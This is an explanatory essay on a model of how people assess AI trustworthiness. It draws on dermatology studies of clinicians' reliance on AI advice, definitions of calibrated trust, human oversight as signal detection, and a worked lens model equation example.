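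The dermatologist with ten equally weighted standards ticked six, crossed out one and left three blank, so her circle is 60% presence, 10% absence and 30% uncertainty. If her trust threshold is 50%, she trusts the program. Suppose she first uses it to decide which patients to see soonest, knowing that she will examine them all anyway. Little can go wrong, so her behaviour threshold is 55% and she follows the program. Later she has to decide whether to send a patient home without a biopsy. A missed melanoma could be fatal, so her behaviour threshold rises to 75% and she examines the lesion herself. Her opinion of the program and her trust in it are the same in both cases.

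The circle also shows some of what "willingness to be vulnerable" means in Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's definition of trust. By trusting the program, the dermatologist accepts one fault she knows about, three questions she can't answer and the chance that some of her ticks are wrong. Even if she knew the program perfectly, an unforeseeable event could still make it fail.

The percentages are a simplification, since Schlicker and colleagues put no numbers on the circle and stress that cues do not simply add up. For example, a single report of a missed melanoma might make the dermatologist doubt several of her ticks at once.

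The thresholds raise another difficulty, which the article doesn't discuss. Both depend only on the presence area, so known faults and missing information have the same effect. According to the model, a colleague with the same thresholds who ticked the same six standards and crossed out the other four would trust and use the program exactly as the dermatologist does. But the two would probably behave differently, because he knows where the program fails and can avoid using it there, while she doesn't know whether it meets the three standards she left blank.

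Some trust researchers would separate these cases. Visser and colleagues describe a view on which distrust is more than a lack of trust. People with low trust expect little good from the other party, whereas people with high distrust expect harm and stay vigilant. Someone can have high trust and high distrust at once, using the opportunities a system offers while watching it closely. Visser and colleagues concede that this view has had little empirical testing. The circle could represent it, though, since it already shows absence and uncertainty as separate areas.

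### Three meanings of "calibrated trust"

Researchers who want people to trust AI systems neither too much nor too little usually say that trust should be calibrated. Schlicker and colleagues find three definitions of this term in the literature and object to each.

1. **Perceived trustworthiness matches actual trustworthiness.** Schlicker and colleagues have no quarrel with this aim, but they think "accurate trustworthiness assessment" is a simpler name for it.
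2. **Trust matches a characteristic of the system, usually its accuracy.** They object that this definition skips the assessment on which trust depends. It is also unclear how an amount of trust could match a fact about a system.
3. **People accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones.** They would call this calibrated trusting behaviour, or appropriate reliance. It is something one hopes will follow from an accurate assessment.

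The first objection is mostly about words, and *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* avoids the dispute by calling an accurate assessment one facet of trust calibration. The second is more serious, and an experiment by Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, shows why. They asked 418 people in the United Kingdom to each judge 15 predictions made by a program that classifies skin lesions. Participants rated every prediction on sliders and completed a general questionnaire about their trust in the system. The researchers rescaled the trust scores to run from 0 to 1 and compared them with several measures of the program's performance, including accuracy, precision and recall.

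The average questionnaire score was 0.73. In most groups, the score came closest to the program's recall, while ratings of single predictions came closest to its accuracy on the cases participants had seen. The researchers suspect these matches may be due to chance. There is also no reason why a trust score of 0.73 should correspond to a recall of 73%, because the two scales measure different things. The researchers' choice of performance measure partly determined whether participants counted as well calibrated.

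A person can also be calibrated by one definition and not by another. A dermatologist who knows exactly which of her standards a program meets is calibrated by the first definition. If she ignores its advice because the stakes are high, she will reject many correct outputs and won't be calibrated by the third. Someone who accepts every output out of habit is calibrated by the third definition as long as the program is right.

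### Accurate and justified assessments

Schlicker and colleagues also complain that the term can confuse accurate assessments with justified ones, in which a person uses the available cues well but may still be wrong. Suppose the dermatologist's clinic buys a new camera that takes slightly darker pictures, and the program often misreads dark pictures. The manufacturer tested it only with older cameras, so the manual doesn't mention the problem. After carefully considering the manual and her months of good results with the program, the dermatologist concludes that it will work on today's photographs. Her assessment is justified but wrong. A colleague who expects the program to fail because of a dislike for the manufacturer's logo is right about today's photographs, but only by luck.

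If researchers recorded only whether trust matched performance, they would credit the colleague and fault the dermatologist. They might then send her on a training course, which would not help because what she needs is a warning about dark pictures.

Ventura and colleagues tested a warning of this kind. They told one group that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the program's prediction, even though the lesion was the same. This group and people who had seen no example predictions differed in how closely their ratings of single predictions matched the program's performance, but only on about half of the performance measures. The general questionnaire showed no such difference once the researchers controlled for participants' propensity to trust and other background factors.

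The information participants received beforehand explained only about 3% of the variation in the gap between their trust ratings of single predictions and the program's performance. The set of 15 cases they saw explained about 31%, and the researchers conclude that experience with a system matters more than introductory information. But 31% is probably too high an estimate of the effect of experience. The program performed better on some sets than on others, so the gap would have varied between sets even if every participant had given the same rating. The sets explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

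### Judging a system and judging one output

A user who knows a program's error rate, such as the 5% in the dermatologist's documentation, still can't tell which outputs are wrong. Rejecting five of every hundred outputs at random would catch an error in only about one batch in four, and would discard nearly five correct outputs each time.

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, put 223 dermatologists in this position. Each classified 24 images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, then saw an AI system's advice and could revise the answer. The researchers deliberately made the advice wrong on five images. They told participants that the system was about 80% accurate, but not which recommendations were wrong.

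The advice raised the dermatologists' accuracy by only about one percentage point, to 65%. They would have done better by always following the system, which was right on 79% of the images. An overall accuracy figure can therefore help someone decide whether to follow a system by default, even though it doesn't show which of the system's answers are wrong.

When a dermatologist was wrong and the system was right, the dermatologist switched to the correct answer in 10% of cases. When the dermatologist was right and the system was wrong, the dermatologist kept the correct answer in 85.6% of cases and gave it up in 14.4%, so they lost right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. They mostly kept their first answer in both situations, which makes the 85.6% weak evidence of good judgement. The comparison is rough because the researchers counted answers near the middle of the scale as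 wrong, so some dermatologists who gave up a right answer may only have become unsure. On a finer measure of how far people moved toward the advice, correct advice had slightly more influence than incorrect advice.

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of health professionals who used AI advice, including the one by Küper and colleagues. They conclude that individual clinicians often could not reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Trust did look fairly sensible across groups, since more experienced clinicians generally trusted AI less and also had less to gain from it.

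Explaining the AI's advice did not reliably solve the problem. Of the 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In some studies explanations exposed bad advice, but in others they made it more convincing. Jackson and colleagues also note that only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings and only three used large language models, so the results may not apply to the chatbots now available to doctors.

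### What human oversight requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Schlicker and colleagues argue that effective oversight requires an accurate trustworthiness assessment, because overseers must be able to tell when to rely on an output and when to reject it. This is convincing if overseers assess each output, but an accurate assessment of the system as a whole isn't enough to tell them which outputs to reject. Schlicker and colleagues recognise that users have to assess both the system and its individual outputs, but they don't work out what actual trustworthiness means for a single output.

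Langer and Baum, who co-authored the TrAM, later helped develop a more detailed account of oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). It describes monitoring as signal detection, in which overseers gather cues until they have enough evidence of a problem to intervene. In this account, which cites the TrAM, success depends on which cues are available and how overseers detect and interpret them.

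They also distinguish between levels of oversight. A radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report for one patient works in real time on a single output. A developer looking for declining performance over weeks, or someone checking whether a system treats different groups fairly, works with aggregate data. These levels require different cues because a single report can't show a slow decline, and aggregate statistics can't show that today's report is wrong. Even a perfect assessment prevents no harm unless overseers have the authority, skill and time to intervene.

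Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell a signal from noise from their readiness to raise an alarm. Moving a trust threshold in the TrAM changes only the readiness. Consistent with this, Küper and colleagues found that dermatologists who trusted the system more were more likely to accept its correct advice, but also more likely to give up a right answer for its incorrect advice. To tell good outputs from bad ones, people need cues that differ between them, such as a warning that an image is unlike those in the training data.

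### Why trust is hard to measure

A researcher who wants to test the TrAM has to measure perceived trustworthiness, trust and behaviour separately, and common questionnaires don't do this. Schlicker and colleagues criticise a widely used scale of trust in automation, published by Jian and co-authors in 2000, because its total score mixes different concepts. The item "The system has integrity" concerns trustworthiness, "I can trust the system" concerns trust, and "I am familiar with the system" concerns neither, since people can trust a system they have never used. They recommend following the example of a questionnaire by Mayer and Davis, in which employees say whether top management is capable and, separately, whether they would let management have complete control over their future in the company.

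Better wording may not be enough to get separate ratings of trust and trustworthiness. In the experiment by Ventura and colleagues, participants rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy, and the correlations between the three ratings ranged from 0.87 to 0.93, out of a maximum of 1. People may not separate these ideas in everyday thinking, or they may have set three neighbouring sliders to similar positions to save effort. Behaviour can provide further evidence, which is why the robo-advisor experiment in *Formal verification for robo-advisors* recorded how much people invested as well as how much trust they reported.

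Standards and cues are even harder to measure. Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge that people may be unable to state their standards at first and may not know which cues they used. Researchers can instead infer the cues from a person's judgements.

### A test with the lens model equation

Psychologists who work with Brunswik's lens model have an equation for this purpose, which the TrAM article does not use. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) sets out the equation, and *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) describes its use in medicine, business and education. In one study covered by the meta-analysis, three pathologists judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, from 193 biopsy slides. Their judgements had almost no correlation with how long the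 patients lived.

To apply it, a researcher could show the dermatologist descriptions of 60 programs that differ in their cues, such as test accuracy, certification and the look of the interface. She rates how trustworthy each program seems. The researcher separately works out how many of her standards each program meets, which serves as its actual trustworthiness for her. One linear regression then predicts actual trustworthiness from the cues, and another predicts her ratings from the same cues. The equation combines the results:

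r = G · Re · Rs + C · √(1 − Re²) · √(1 − Rs²)

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| r | Correlation between her ratings and actual trustworthiness | To be calculated |
| G | Correlation between the predictions of the two regressions, which shows how well her use of the cues matches their real value | 0.7 |
| Re | Correlation between actual trustworthiness and its prediction from the cues, which shows how informative the cues are | 0.8 |
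| Rs | Correlation between her ratings and their prediction from the cues, which shows how consistently she uses the cues | 0.9 |
| C | Correlation between the parts of actual trustworthiness and of her ratings that the regressions leave unexplained | 0.1 |

The first part of the equation is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504. The second is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.436, or about 0.026. Together they give r = 0.53, so her ratings follow actual trustworthiness only moderately well. The second part is often this small, and Kaufmann and colleagues cite an average of 0.08 for C in earlier research.

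The researcher can now work out which change would help most. If the dermatologist weighted the cues perfectly, G would be 1 and r would rise to 0.75. If she kept her present weights but applied them with perfect consistency, Rs would be 1 and r would rise only to 0.56. If vendors published better cues that raised Re to 0.95, and she used them as well as she uses the present ones, r would be 0.61. In this case, training would improve r more than extra documentation would.

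The equation's terms correspond roughly to the TrAM's four conditions. Re reflects the relevance and availability of cues, and G reflects their detection and utilization. The equation can't separate detection from utilization, because a cue has no weight in a person's ratings if she overlooked it or if she dismissed it. Eye tracking could help distinguish the two. The four conditions don't include consistency, which Rs measures, although someone who weighs the same evidence differently from day to day will make mistakes.

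The method has drawbacks for this purpose. Scholten and colleagues point out that it assumes fixed weights, so it can't capture how people change their use of cues as they learn. The regressions are also linear, whereas Schlicker and colleagues expect people to combine cues nonlinearly. And a correlation doesn't show whether ratings are too high or too low overall. If the dermatologist rated every program 20 points too high, r would stay the same.

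The TrAM defines actual trustworthiness relative to the trustor's standards, so the researcher also needs a separate set of correct values for each participant, and has to get these from people who may struggle to say what their standards are. Using one set for everybody would measure how well participants' judgments match the researcher's standards instead of their own. The problem is smaller for single outputs. Whether a lesion is malignant doesn't depend on the participant's standards, so a researcher could have participants rate individual diagnoses and compare the ratings with biopsy results.
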